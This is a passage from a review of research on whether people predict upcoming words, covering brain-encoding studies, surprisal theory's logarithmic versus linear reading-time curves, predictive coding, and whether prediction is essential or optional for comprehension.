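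The researchers used an encoding model, a statistical model that estimates brain activity from a description of what the person hears. They described each word by a vector, a list of 50 numbers derived from the company the word keeps in a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. For one electrode and one moment relative to the start of the word, the model is a weighted sum:

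estimated activity = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅₀x₅₀

Here x₁ to x₅₀ are the numbers in the word's vector and b₀ to b₅₀ are weights, which are the same for every word. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside a tenth of the words in the story.
2. Use the rest to find the weights that bring the estimates closest to the recorded activity.
3. Use those weights to estimate the activity for the words set aside, and repeat until every word has had its turn.
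4. Correlate the estimates with the recorded activity across all the words. This correlation is the model's score.

The researchers did this separately for each electrode at 161 moments, from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. A score above chance at 500 milliseconds before the word means that the word's identity carries information about brain activity half a second earlier. The statistical model "predicts" activity that has already happened from a word the researcher already knows, which is different from the listener predicting the word.

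At the 160 electrodes that responded reliably to words, the score peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but it was above chance as early as 800 milliseconds before. Smoothing the recordings could have shifted the response to a word back in time by at most 93 milliseconds, so it cannot explain scores above chance that early. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain continuously predicts the next word, and they presented this as one of several principles it shares with language models.

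The 800-millisecond result calls for caution. The story contains about 2.8 words per second, so the listener had yet to hear about two of the words before the target word. When the researchers used vectors from the language model GPT-2 instead, the models outperformed those using the original vectors as early as four seconds, or about 11 words, before the target word. GPT-2's vector for a word also contains information about the words before it, so the early scores may not reflect prediction at all.

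Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that their result came from neighbouring words being related. They gave each word a random vector, so that related words no longer had similar vectors, and the score before the word began stayed above chance, even after they removed repeated two-word sequences. Before the current word began, a model with the vectors of both the previous word and the current one also did better than a model with only the previous word's vector.

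Their most interesting test used the 38% of words in the story that were not among GPT-2's five most likely candidates. Before such a word began, the vector of GPT-2's top candidate predicted brain activity better than the vector of the actual word. Afterwards the reverse was true. The researchers took this as proof that activity before the word reflects what the listener predicts. But GPT-2 computes its top candidate entirely from the preceding words, so that candidate is more closely related to them than a surprising word is. A brain that was only processing the preceding words would therefore show the same pattern.

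### Information from words already heard

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) developed the objection in full in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. In "Sherlock Holmes" or "pine tree", the second word makes the first easier to guess. An encoding model given "Holmes" can therefore estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock", which the listener has probably just heard, even if the listener did not expect "Holmes".

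An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one feature of words correlates at 0.3 between neighbouring words, and the brain's response to a word correlates at 0.2 with that word's feature and is otherwise noise. The response will then correlate with the next word's feature at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Correlations in this kind of research are often that small, and a few thousand words are enough to make 0.06 statistically significant.

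To test the objection, Schönmann and colleagues applied the same analysis to things that cannot predict. They first replicated the main findings in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Before a word began, its vector gave above-chance estimates of brain activity, and the estimates were better for words that GPT-2 had ranked first. They then replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, measured as loudness and energy in eight frequency bands. The next word's vector gave above-chance estimates of the sound of earlier words, and these estimates were also better when the next word was predictable. They found the same pattern when they used the vectors of the earlier words in place of brain activity, and when they analysed the podcast Goldstein and colleagues had used.

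A second set of recordings, from 27 people listening to computer-generated speech, strengthens the case. The advantage for predictable words was absent from the sound of this speech and did not appear reliably in the brain recordings. If the advantage in brain recordings came from listeners' predictions, it is not obvious why it should depend on the acoustics.

The earlier precautions did not help. Removing repeated two-word sequences did not stop the model from estimating the preceding sound, even with random vectors, probably because regularities in language do not depend on exact repetition. "The" follows short words such as "in", "of" and "on", so a model that sees hundreds of instances of "the" can learn what usually comes before it, even if each sequence occurs only once. Schönmann and colleagues also tried subtracting from each vector everything that the previous word's vector could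 account for. The adjusted vectors no longer gave any information about one another, but the model could still estimate the preceding sound from them. The adjusted vector for "the" still differs from every other word's vector, which is enough for the model to learn the regularities again.

This shows that the encoding results can arise without prediction, but not that they do. Schönmann and colleagues do not dispute that people predict language. They suggest that the method could still work if researchers measured how much information the text provides about the next word, and then showed that the brain recordings contain more. Their own MEG recordings did not contain more, but recordings from inside the skull are less noisy and might. In a commentary on their study, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) adds that encoding models are correlational and calls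 for experiments that test causes.

### Whether the early activity resembles the response to the word

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, analysed the same Sherlock Holmes recordings and the podcast recordings, but partly disagree with Schönmann and colleagues. They removed from each word's vector whatever it shared with the previous eight words (about two seconds), and the scores before the word hardly changed. They concluded that correlations between neighbouring words could not explain the scores. However, their method is a more thorough version of the subtraction that failed in the test with speech sounds, so the scores may have stayed nearly the same for the same reason.

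Azizpour and colleagues' other tests are more informative. If listeners pre-activate "kite", some of the activity before the word should resemble the activity the word produces. The researchers therefore fitted a model to activity about 300 milliseconds after words began, when the response is strongest, and used it to estimate activity at other times. The model worked before the word only within a period of at most 400 milliseconds. Most of the earlier activity that the encoding models had picked up differed from the activity words produce.

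This is evidence against strong pre-activation, in which the brain produces an early copy of its response to the word, but it does not exclude weaker forms. The same test showed that the response to a word keeps changing after the word begins, so a model fitted at one moment fails at others even when the listener has certainly heard the word. The brain might also represent a pre-activated meaning differently from a meaning evoked by the sound of the word.

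Azizpour and colleagues also tested whether using the next word's vector along with the current word's improves estimates of brain activity. If listeners pre-activate the next word, its vector should help while they are still hearing the current one. It helped only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, by which time the next word had usually started. The vectors of previous words helped straight away. The recordings therefore contain lasting traces of words already heard, as the objection requires, but the analysis did not detect the next word in advance.

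Goldstein and colleagues, using random vectors and the same podcast, found that adding the upcoming word did help. But they controlled only for the previous word, and 800 milliseconds before a word begins, the listener is hearing an even earlier one. The two teams also used different vectors and selected electrodes differently, so the conflict is not fully resolved.

### How far the objection reaches

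Schönmann and colleagues' objection applies most directly to encoding models, but it also applies to decoding, in which researchers try to identify the next word from brain activity. Goldstein and colleagues did this with some success from about a second before the word. However, a decoder that detects the brain's response to "Sherlock" can output "Holmes" because the two words usually occur together, even if the listener wasn't expecting "Holmes".

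Comparisons between sentences that lead to the same word do not involve a model that could learn regularities from a text, but they face a milder form of the same problem, because two contexts that lead to "baby" usually have more in common than two contexts chosen at random. Researchers can reduce this similarity through experimental design, as Wang, Brothers and colleagues did with "bank", and could measure what remains by comparing the contexts' word vectors before looking at any brain activity. These experiments provide reasonably good evidence that readers pre-activate meaning. The evidence that they pre-activate spelling is better controlled, but it comes from effects that last only tens of milliseconds.

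The objection hardly affects the slow negative potentials, because researchers do not use them to identify a word. Constraining and unconstraining contexts contain different words, which could produce different slow responses, but this is less of a concern than in continuous speech because a nearly silent second precedes the last word. The bigger problem is establishing that the potentials reflect pre-activation rather than attention or memory.

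The studies that best control the preceding words also give readers the most time. Wang and colleagues presented one word per second, about a quarter of adults' silent reading speed. Azizpour and colleagues raise a similar concern about later experiments by Wang's group, in which a one-second gap before the expected word may have encouraged deliberate guessing. Recordings of people listening to stories avoid that problem, but researchers have not yet found a way to separate the listener's expectations from the regularities of the story.

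## Reading times and the probability of the next word

Most of the brain recordings came from people who saw one word at a time, at a pace the experimenter chose. In eye-tracking studies, readers can set their own pace. In 1981, Ehrlich and Rayner used two such experiments to show that predictable words are easier to read. The first put the same word into two contexts, one that made it likely and one that did not. The second put a likely word and an unlikely word into the same context. Wong and colleagues report that readers in both experiments skipped predictable words more often, and looked at them for less time when they did not skip them.

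The first design keeps the word the same, so its length and familiarity cannot explain the result, and the second keeps the context the same, which rules out differences between contexts. Many later studies have confirmed the effect, but, like a smaller N400, it could be explained by either pre-activation or integration. Researchers have therefore asked how exactly reading time changes as a word becomes less probable, because simple theories of pre-activation and surprisal theory predict different curves.

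### Surprisal theory

Hale proposed in 2001 that the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal, and Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, a paper published in final form in 2008, gave a reason why this might be so. In terms of reading time, the claim is:

reading time = a + b × surprisal(word) = a − b × log₂ P(word | context)

Here *a* covers everything else that affects reading time, such as the word's length, and *b* is the number of milliseconds that each bit of surprisal adds.

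Levy assumes that readers consider many interpretations of a sentence at once and give each a probability. An interpretation covers the whole sentence, including the part still to come. Each new word rules out some interpretations, and the reader divides their probability among the rest. Levy measures the work this takes by how much the probabilities change, calculated as relative entropy. Yan and colleagues used the same quantity to measure how much "an" should change expectations about "kite".

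Suppose that a reader gives four interpretations probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, and that the next word is compatible only with the last two. The word's probability was 15% + 10% = 25%, so its surprisal is 2 bits. Once the reader has seen it, the last two interpretations have probabilities of 60% and 40%, each four times as high as before. The relative entropy is 0.6 × log₂ 4 + 0.4 × log₂ 4, which is also 2 bits. The two quantities always match, because every surviving interpretation *T* grows by the same factor, 1 / P(word | context):

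Σ P(T | context, word) × log₂ [P(T | context, word) / P(T | context)] = log₂ [1 / P(word | context)]

The proof requires each interpretation to specify the exact words of the sentence. If an interpretation were only a mental picture of a scene, a word's surprisal could differ from the size of the change in the reader's beliefs. A reader who is sure the next word is "sofa" or "couch", and thinks them equally likely, gets one bit of surprisal from either word, but pictures the same scene. In Levy's theory, processing difficulty therefore comes from working out which words the writer chose as well as what the writer meant.

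The theory also implies that only the probability of the word that appears matters, so strongly expecting a different word should not slow readers further. This fits Luke and Christianson's finding that wrong predictions generally did not slow readers down. The theory further implies that grammar and meaning affect reading time only by changing the word's probability. For example, readers are slower at "who" in "a performer bowed who had really impressed the audience" than in "a performer who had really impressed the audience bowed". Hardly anyone would supply "who" in a cloze task in either case, but the first construction is much rarer, so "who" is even less probable there. The theory can explain the delay only if a difference between two very small probabilities has a noticeable effect on reading time.

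### Two possible curves

The main alternative to the logarithmic curve is a straight line. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, derive it from a simple model of guessing. Before each word, the reader guesses one continuation, choosing each word as often as its probability warrants. A correct guess lets the reader go on at normal speed, and a wrong one costs some fixed extra time:

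average reading time = normal time + (1 − P) × extra time

The same straight line would appear if readers pre-activated many words at once, each in proportion to its probability. *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* (Brothers and Kuperberg, 2021) calls this proportional pre-activation.

The two laws differ most for improbable words. Halving a word's probability adds one bit of surprisal whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.001 to 0.0005, so under the logarithmic law both falls slow the reader equally. Under the linear law the first fall slows the reader 500 times as much as the second, because the probability drops by 0.25 rather than 0.0005.

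Brothers and Kuperberg fitted both the linear and the logarithmic law to the same reading times. The linear estimate was 27 milliseconds across the whole range of probability from 0 to 100%, and the logarithmic estimate was 11 milliseconds for each tenfold fall in probability. A tenfold fall is about 3.3 bits, so the logarithmic estimate is about 3.3 milliseconds per bit.

| Fall in probability | Surprisal added | Slowing under the logarithmic law | Slowing under the linear law |
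|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 1 bit | 3.3 ms | 6.8 ms |
| 0.001 to 0.0005 | 1 bit | 3.3 ms | 0.01 ms |

Which law is right matters for Gough's objection that most predictions are wrong. The average content word in Luke and Christianson's passages had a cloze probability of 0.13, which gives it about 12 bits less surprisal than one of 32,768 equally likely words. That difference would shorten reading time by roughly 40 milliseconds under the logarithmic law but only 3.5 under the linear one. Context would therefore speed up reading at almost every word if the logarithmic law is right, but mainly at the few words readers could have guessed if the linear law is right.

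### Evidence from ordinary text

Smith and Levy tested the curve on two sets of reading times. In one, ten people each read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text while a camera tracked their eyes, which gave 166,522 usable measurements. In the other, 32 students did self-paced reading, pressing a button to reveal each word, which gave 51,552 measurements. Smith and Levy estimated probabilities with a language model based mainly on counts of three-word sequences in a large collection of British English. They then fitted a flexible curve, allowing for the length and frequency of each word.

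Reading time was a logarithmic function of a word's probability, from near certainty down to one in a million. A drop from one in 100,000 to one in a million slowed readers as much as a drop from one in ten to one in a hundred. Nine of the ten people in the eye-tracking data showed the effect individually. In the self-paced data, the delay began only on the word after the improbable one and lasted until the third word after it, but the total delay was about the same as in the eye-tracking data.

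This is strong evidence against simple guessing. A reader would almost never guess a word with a probability below one in 100,000, so if readers were guessing, differences in probability among such words should not affect reading time. However, Brothers and Kuperberg point out that Smith and Levy did not choose their texts to separate probability from other properties of words, and that their language model ignored most of the context. Probabilities based on three-word sequences correlate at about 0.8 with word frequency, which is known to have a logarithmic effect on reading time. If the statistical adjustment for frequency was imperfect, some of the frequency effect could have been mistaken for an effect of context.

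### A controlled experiment

Brothers and Kuperberg chose 216 target words and wrote three sentences for each, with identical words just before and after the target. For example, all three sentences for "glasses" contained the phrase "has to wear glasses in class", but one mentioned the person's terrible vision, another how different the person looks in glasses, and the third a mother who was adamant about wearing them. About 90 people completed each sentence fragment in a cloze task. The target words had average cloze probabilities of 91%, 20% and 1% in the three versions.

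In the main experiment, 216 people read the sentences by self-paced reading. The total reading times for the target word and the two words after it were 933, 953 and 957 milliseconds. The table compares the differences between these totals with those each law predicts, using the slopes quoted above.

| Fall in cloze probability | Linear law | Logarithmic law | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% to 20% | 19 ms | 7 ms | 20 ms |
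| 20% to 1% | 5 ms | 14 ms | 4 ms |

The uncertainty on each observed difference was about 7 milliseconds, so the data fit the linear law well and the logarithmic law poorly.

In a second experiment, 36 students heard the beginning of a sentence and then named a picture of the target. They took 424, 597 and 644 milliseconds for targets of high, middle and low probability, and the linear law fitted every student's responses better than the logarithmic law. Brothers and Kuperberg also combined eight earlier eye-tracking experiments, with 218 readers in total, and the linear law again fitted best. This third result is less decisive. The linear law fitted the duration of the first look at the word better in five of the eight experiments, and the logarithmic law in three. For the total time before the eyes move on, each law fitted better in four. The middle category in these experiments also had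 an average probability of 52%, so they provide little information about improbable words.

Brothers and Kuperberg also argue that it would be inefficient for readers to pre-activate thousands of improbable words, since pre-activation takes resources and most of those words will never appear. This argument holds only if the logarithmic law requires such pre-activation, and other explanations of the law do not involve it.

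### Larger data sets and a replication

Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed six public data sets with over 2.2 million measurements. In the largest, 178 people read stories by self-paced reading. Others used eye tracking, including one in which 14 people read a whole Agatha Christie novel and the Provo Corpus, which has 84 readers. One used the Maze task, in which people choose between the true next word and a distractor at every step. The researchers took word probabilities from five language models, ranging from a simple one based on word counts to GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion weights.

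They fitted statistical models to half of each data set and compared how well the models predicted reading times in a quarter they had set aside. One model assumed that reading time was linear in a word's probability, others assumed that it was linear in surprisal raised to a fixed power, and another could take any shape. The model linear in probability did worse than every model based on surprisal. Surprisal to the power of one, which is the logarithmic law, did best among the models with a fixed shape, and the model free to take any shape was not significantly better. Under the linear law, reading time should hardly change once a word's probability falls below about 2%, but it kept rising as probability fell further.

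Shain and colleagues found that a curve somewhat steeper than the logarithm fitted better in the largest data set, and also when the probabilities came from the two largest language models. They think that GPT-3 may have been trained on the texts, which would make its surprisals too low for the most surprising words. They also acknowledge that statistical models with somewhat different powers of surprisal often performed almost equally well. The evidence against the linear law is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an exact logarithm.

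The result extends beyond English. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, found that reading time rose linearly with surprisal in languages from five families. However, the three analyses of ordinary text are not fully independent, because Levy is an author of all of them.

Shain and colleagues also re-analysed Brothers and Kuperberg's self-paced reading data, using probabilities from GPT-2, a smaller language model, instead of the cloze task. With these probabilities, the logarithmic law fitted better than the linear one, and GPT-2's probabilities explained the reading times as well as the cloze scores had.

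The same reading times can support either law, depending on which probabilities the researcher uses, so any test of the law also tests those probabilities. The three versions of the sentences have average cloze scores of 91%, 20% and 1%, so the second fall adds about twice as many bits as the first. The three-word model that Smith and Levy used gives the target words much lower average probabilities of 2.1%, 0.5% and 0.3%, so the second fall adds only about a third as many bits as the first. With these probabilities, a logarithmic law would predict a large delay followed by a small one, which is what happened. But the three-word model is a poor guide to what these readers expected, and Brothers and Kuperberg found that adding it to the cloze scores did not improve predictions of reading times.

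With 90 respondents, a cloze task cannot distinguish a probability of one in 500 from one in 100,000, and the logarithmic law's predictions are most distinctive in that range. Language models can distinguish such probabilities, but their estimates may differ systematically from those of readers. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory (2026)* lists studies that found logarithmic curves, flatter curves and steeper ones, and one study in which the shape depended on the language model.

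In *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences, but tracked readers' eyes instead of having them press a button. They found a logarithmic curve both for the first look at a word and for the total time before readers moved on. The curve was clearest with probabilities from GPT-2, and skipping appeared to follow it too. Since the sentences were the same, poor control of the materials cannot explain the logarithmic result. The current evidence best supports a nearly logarithmic relationship for eye movements, and suggests that the linear result came partly from the cloze scores and perhaps partly from the button-pressing task.

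The N400 may relate to word probability differently than reading times do. *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions* reports that a linear function fitted the N400 better for expected words and a logarithmic function fitted it better for unexpected ones, even when all the probabilities came from GPT-2. A model with both terms fitted the first data set best, and the result held in four others. Shain and colleagues looked for the same mixture in reading times. Adding probability to surprisal improved the fit in only two of the six data sets, and in the larger of these, more probable words took longer to read, the opposite of what pre-activation would predict. The N400 and reading times may therefore reflect partly different processes.

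### What the curve implies about pre-activation

A logarithmic law is weaker evidence against pre-activation than the debate first assumed, because Smith and Levy show that a reader who guesses can also produce a logarithmic curve. The debate began with the idea that a linear law would support pre-activation and a logarithmic one would count against it. Suppose readers process a word in fragments, such as sounds or groups of letters, and guess each fragment separately. The word's probability is the product of its fragments' probabilities, and its reading time is the sum of their times. A logarithm turns products into sums, so as the number of fragments grows, the total time approaches a logarithmic function of the word's probability, whatever rule relates time to probability for a single fragment.

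The example of a word made of ten equally predictable fragments shows how quickly this happens. If the word's probability is *P*, each fragment has a probability of P^(1/10). If each wrong guess about a fragment adds one unit of time, the average added time is 10 × (1 − P^(1/10)).

| Probability of the word | Cost if readers guess the whole word | Cost if readers guess ten fragments |
|---|---|---|
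| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.69 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 4.99 |

If readers predict whole words, the second tenfold fall in a word's probability slows reading by a tenth as much as the first. If they predict fragments, the two falls slow reading by 1.63 and 1.30 units, which is fairly close to the equal slowdowns of a logarithmic relationship. Fragments would also be easier to predict than words, since there are far fewer possible next sounds than words. It is less clear that readers process printed words in as many as ten steps.

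The logarithmic law is also compatible with no pre-activation. Smith and Levy describe a theory by Norris in which a reader collects noisy visual evidence about a word until one candidate passes a threshold of certainty. A probable word starts closer to the threshold, and each sample of evidence moves it forward by about the same amount on a logarithmic scale, so the time needed falls linearly with the logarithm of the word's probability. Context only has to affect how much evidence the reader needs, and it could do so after the word is in view. In its original form, this theory cannot explain why the delay in self-paced reading appears only after the word has left the screen.

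Smith and Levy conclude that if the effect comes from processing before the word appears, readers must be able to prepare for a very large number of words at once, each to a finely graded degree. They find it harder to accept that the effect arises after the word appears, as readers integrate it with the context, because they see no obvious reason for the difficulty of integration to follow the logarithm of probability so exactly. A statement of the obvious, for example, is easy to integrate but improbable, since people rarely make it.

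Levy's derivation falls between these positions. It requires the reader to have some expectations about the sentence before the word arrives, which is prediction in a minimal sense, but it attributes processing difficulty to revising those expectations afterwards. Shain and colleagues accept the evidence for pre-activation and consider it compatible with their result, since the interpretations a reader is considering could include words not yet seen. In their view, the data rule out only the idea that context helps mainly by letting readers process highly predictable words early. Wong and colleagues likewise point out that surprisal theory leaves the mechanism largely unspecified, and they refer readers to a review by Staub.

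Experiments that replace a word with other letters until the reader's eyes reach it provide more evidence about timing. The replacement prevents readers from getting the usual blurred glimpse of the word. Shain and colleagues note that this repeatedly eliminates the effect of predictability on the earliest measures of reading, but not on later measures or the N400. One explanation is that context mainly helps people identify a word while it is still blurred, which would be an early effect but would depend on some visual information about the word. Shain and colleagues suggest instead that the wrong letters delay the start of processing or lead readers to rely less on their expectations.

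Another way to test for prediction is to give readers a second task. In *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, 175 people read short articles word by word while also keeping track of the colour of the letters. The harder the second task, the less predictability affected reading time, and a further 96 people showed the same pattern. This suggests that distracted readers prepared less for upcoming words. If unpredictable words simply took more work after they appeared, one might expect distraction to increase the effect. But distracted readers may just have understood less of the context, which would make every word less predictable to them.

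Wilcox and colleagues provide a third kind of evidence, that the entropy of a context helps to predict how long people spend on the next word. Pickering and Gambi had in mind an effect on reading the context itself. The effect on the next word is weaker evidence of prediction, partly because words in uncertain contexts also tend to have high surprisal.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding, a broader theory of the brain, would make prediction part of recognising any word. It holds that each level of processing continually predicts the activity of the level below, and that only the prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual activity, travels upwards. *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* (Copeland and Payne, 2026) assesses how well the theory explains reading.

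In a version of the theory with three levels, for meaning, words and spelling, a reader who has reached "fly a" expects something like a kite at the level of meaning. This expectation produces a prediction about words, which produces one about letters. If "kite" appears, the letters match, little error travels upwards and the reader's interpretation barely changes. If "airplane" appears, the error is large, and each level adjusts its expectations over repeated cycles until the error shrinks. Under the theory, the brain can also weight errors by their reliability, so a reader relies more on context when the print is smudged.

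Copeland and Payne find that predictive coding explains why predictable words are easier to recognise, take less time to read and produce a smaller N400. They consider other findings difficult to reconcile with the theory, including the positive wave at the front of the head that follows an unexpected but sensible word. They also mention recent work that relates brain activity to eye movements in natural reading. Wong and colleagues describe one difficulty in relating the two. Readers typically look at a word for 200 to 250 milliseconds, so their eyes have usually moved on by the time the N400 peaks. Copeland and Payne conclude that predictive coding is useful but probably not the only basic mechanism of language processing.

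The theory does not determine how reading times should vary with a word's probability. Brothers and Kuperberg explained the linear relation they found with a related model, in which higher levels of processing pre-activate features of words in proportion to the words' probability because the brain's resources are limited. The later logarithmic results are evidence against that version of the theory, but another version could relate prediction errors to reading time differently.

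The successes of predictive coding do not establish pre-activation either. Copeland and Payne distinguish predictability, a property of the text, from prediction, something the reader does. Reading times depend on predictability, and predictive coding offers one account of how prediction could produce that dependence. But the levels of a predictive coding model keep exchanging signals while the word is in view, so the model could reproduce much of the effect even if its higher levels sent down their first prediction about "kite" only after the reader had seen the "k".

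## Whether understanding depends on prediction

Researchers no longer dispute that people predict language. Ryskin and Nieuwland write that research has established this "beyond any reasonable doubt", although Nieuwland was the lead author of the replication that found almost no effect of "a" and "an". Falk Huettig and Nivedita Mani, who think their colleagues exaggerate the importance of prediction, argued in 2016 that people can learn and understand languages without it, but they accept that people predict in many situations.

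Most researchers accept that people often pre-activate part of a likely word's meaning, at least when the context is constraining and there is enough time, but they disagree on how often people pre-activate its sound or spelling. Much of the evidence also comes from university students reading or hearing their first language. People may predict without needing to do so to understand language, so Ryskin and Nieuwland list whether prediction is essential or optional among the open questions.

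Calling prediction "essential" to understanding could mean that it happens at every word or that people could not understand without it. Prediction could be constant without being necessary. If it is a by-product of retrieving stored words and patterns, as Huettig, Audring and Jackendoff propose, it could accompany almost every word and contribute little to understanding.

The answer also depends on the definition of prediction. In the minimal sense, nobody could understand a sentence without prediction. The disagreement is about whether understanding also requires people to pre-activate features of upcoming words.

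### Arguments for constant prediction

Ryskin and Nieuwland point out that a theory of constant prediction requires fewer mechanisms. If the language system always predicts and corrects itself, the effort of predicting is part of the effort of understanding. A theory of optional prediction requires one mechanism to make predictions and another to judge when they are worth making. Researchers have often attributed that judgment to executive function, the general abilities people use to hold information in mind, control their attention and suppress distractions.

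Simplicity is weak evidence about whether understanding depends on prediction. Huettig and Mani doubt that an organ as complex as the brain works on a single principle. People may also already have the extra mechanism that prediction requires, since anyone who can speak can come up with the next word of a sentence.

Another argument comes from learning. Chang, Dell and Bock's 2006 model predicts the next word, compares the prediction with the word that arrives, and uses the difference to adjust its knowledge of the language. If adults continue to learn this way, they must continue to predict. Less expected words lead to larger adjustments. In a neural network that learns by lowering surprisal, the correction to the score of the word that appeared is proportional to 1 − P(word | context), so a word with a probability of 10% produces a correction nine times as large as a word with a probability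 of 90%.

Some evidence from a memory experiment fits this account. Ryskin and Nieuwland describe how people read "car" either in a sentence about Alfonso biking to work instead of driving, which made the word predictable, or in one about Jason making space for others, which made it less predictable. When people later read "car" in a new sentence, the N400 was smaller than the first time, as usual for a repeated word. But it shrank less if the word had been predictable at first, as one would expect if a small prediction error leaves a small memory trace. Alternatively, people may just pay more attention to unexpected words and so remember them better.

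A second finding is harder to explain by attention. When a sentence led people to expect one word but ended with another, they were later more likely to believe they had seen the expected word than an unrelated one. The expected word must have been active at some point, but it could have come to mind only after people read the surprising ending.

Huettig and Mani object that infants and adults also learn backward regularities, in which a word indicates what came before it. They could not have learned these by predicting the next word. For example, a German noun is a good guide to whether the article before it was "der", "die" or "das", but the article is a poor guide to which noun will follow. Even if children need prediction to learn a language, adults who already know it might understand it without predicting.

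People also show effects of predictability when nobody has asked them to predict. While they listen to stories, the brain's language areas respond more to words with higher surprisal. Ryskin and Nieuwland also cite recordings in which fast responses in the auditory cortex were stronger when the next word was more uncertain. The second result is more useful, because uncertainty depends only on the context and exists before the word arrives. But Ryskin and Nieuwland acknowledge that studies of natural listening often cannot separate prediction from its consequences, and Schönmann and colleagues showed that information about earlier words can easily look like prediction of the next one. These recordings are therefore good evidence that context affects the processing of ordinary speech all the time, but much weaker evidence that listeners constantly pre-activate words.

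### Predicting with the speech production system

Pickering and Gambi propose that people make their most accurate predictions with the system they use to speak. The process has three steps:

1. Listeners work out the words and structure of what they have heard so far, and activate the same words and structure in their own production system. Pickering and Gambi call this covert imitation.
2. They work out what the speaker probably intends to say. For this they use the sentence, the surroundings and general knowledge, and they adjust for things that the speaker does not know.
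3. They run this intention through their production system as if they were about to say it themselves. This activates meaning first, then grammar, then sound, and stops before they move their mouths.

After "The boy went out to the park to fly a", the third step could activate the idea of something that flies, then the noun "kite", and finally its first sound, /k/.

Pickering and Gambi cite estimates, based largely on picture-naming experiments, that it takes 150 to 200 milliseconds to activate a meaning, 70 to 90 to select a word and 180 to 200 to retrieve its sounds, or 400 to 490 in total. At two or three words a second, each word lasts about 330 to 500 milliseconds, so listeners who began predicting only at the previous word would usually have the meaning ready in time, but often not the sound. They can sometimes begin earlier, because speakers plan the meaning of words further ahead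 than their sound, and listeners may do the same. This would explain why experiments find effects of meaning more reliably than effects of word form.

Prediction by production also takes effort. In studies of conversation, people do worst on a second task when they are about to speak, which suggests that preparing words requires attention. Pickering and Gambi conclude that this kind of prediction is optional. Listeners may go through every stage for one word, predict only the meaning of another, and make no prediction for a third.

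However, they do not think all prediction is optional. Their theory also includes prediction by association, which leads people to look at a policeman after "Toby will arrest the…". They suggest that it takes little effort, is largely automatic and is an inherent part of comprehension. They therefore agree with supporters of constant prediction that some pre-activation may always happen, but disagree that the more accurate kind of prediction always does.

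The best evidence that production plays a causal role comes from an experiment by Martin, Branzi and Bar (2018), which Pickering and Gambi describe. People read Spanish sentences one word at a time while saying "ta" in time with the words, which kept their production system busy. This reduced the N400 to articles that did not match the expected noun's gender, but did not change the response to the nouns. Tapping the tongue or hearing a recording of oneself saying "ta" had no such effect. The result needs replication because effects on articles are small and hard to reproduce.

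*Encouraging prediction during production facilitates subsequent comprehension* reports that predictable contexts helped people substantially when their task involved naming objects, but not when they only had to understand sentences. This suggests that people predict more when they have a reason to speak. But in reading, the benefit appeared only after the predictable word, so it could also arise because the word was easier to fit into the sentence once people had read it.

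People with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, often have trouble speaking but understand most of what they hear. If understanding required prediction, and prediction required the system used for speaking, they should understand much less. This is evidence that at least one of these claims is false, although the damage may affect only the later stages of speaking and leave the retrieval of meanings intact.

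### When predictions stop paying off

Huettig and Mani argue that laboratory experiments encourage prediction. The speakers pronounce every word slowly and clearly, pictures show the possible answers, and many sentences have an obvious ending. In an experiment by Huettig, Brouwer and Mitterer, listeners predicted a word when the speech was carefully pronounced, but not when it contained the shortened pronunciations of casual speech. Anticipation in visual-world experiments also depends on speech rate and on how long listeners can look at the pictures, although Kukona found it even at double speed.

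Foreign accents may have a similar effect. *(Not so) Great Expectations*, a study of brain responses to accented speech, found an early response and an N400 effect for native accents, but only the N400 effect for foreign ones. If the early response reflects a mismatch between expected and actual sounds, as the study proposes, listeners predict less about the sounds of foreign-accented speech but still use the context.

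Huettig and Mani accept that people can sometimes predict a word without seeing a picture of what it refers to. In one study, people heard a sentence about Neil Armstrong setting foot on the moon and looked at a round object before they heard "moon", even though the display showed no moon.

Brothers, Swaab and Traxler (2017), in *Goals and strategies influence lexical prediction during sentence comprehension*, tested whether readers predict less when their predictions usually fail. In a self-paced reading task, 252 students read sentences containing test words. Each of the 60 test words, such as "spider", followed either a context that made it highly predictable ("The web had been spun by the large…") or one that did not ("Alex said he wanted to watch the large…"). Each student saw half the test words in each kind of context.

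The groups differed only in how another 180 sentences ended. Each of these sentences strongly suggested an ending, such as "net" after "The volleyball shot barely made it over the…". One group always saw the expected ending, another saw it half the time, and a third saw only unexpected endings such as "car". Across all 240 sentences, the share of predictable words was 87.5%, 50% and 12.5%, respectively. The benefit of a predictable context for the test words fell from 26 to 18 to 4 milliseconds, and the last figure was not significantly different from zero.

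Several checks suggest that the students adjusted how much they predicted. Reading times for unpredictable words hardly differed between the groups, so readers in the third group lost the benefit of prediction rather than recovering better from surprises. They were not just paying less attention either, because every group read common words about 12 milliseconds faster than rare ones. Students answered 97% of the comprehension questions correctly, with no significant difference between groups. Those who gained almost nothing from predictable contexts therefore still understood the sentences well enough to answer true-or-false questions about as accurately as the others.

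This is the strongest evidence that prediction is optional, but readers might instead always predict and learn how far to trust a suggestive sentence. For the three groups, the expected word appeared in 100%, 57% and 14% of the 210 sentences that strongly suggested an ending. The table shows what would happen if readers used these figures as the probability of the expected word. The linear column assumes a benefit of 28 milliseconds for a word that is certain to appear, and the logarithmic column assumes 3.3 milliseconds per bit.

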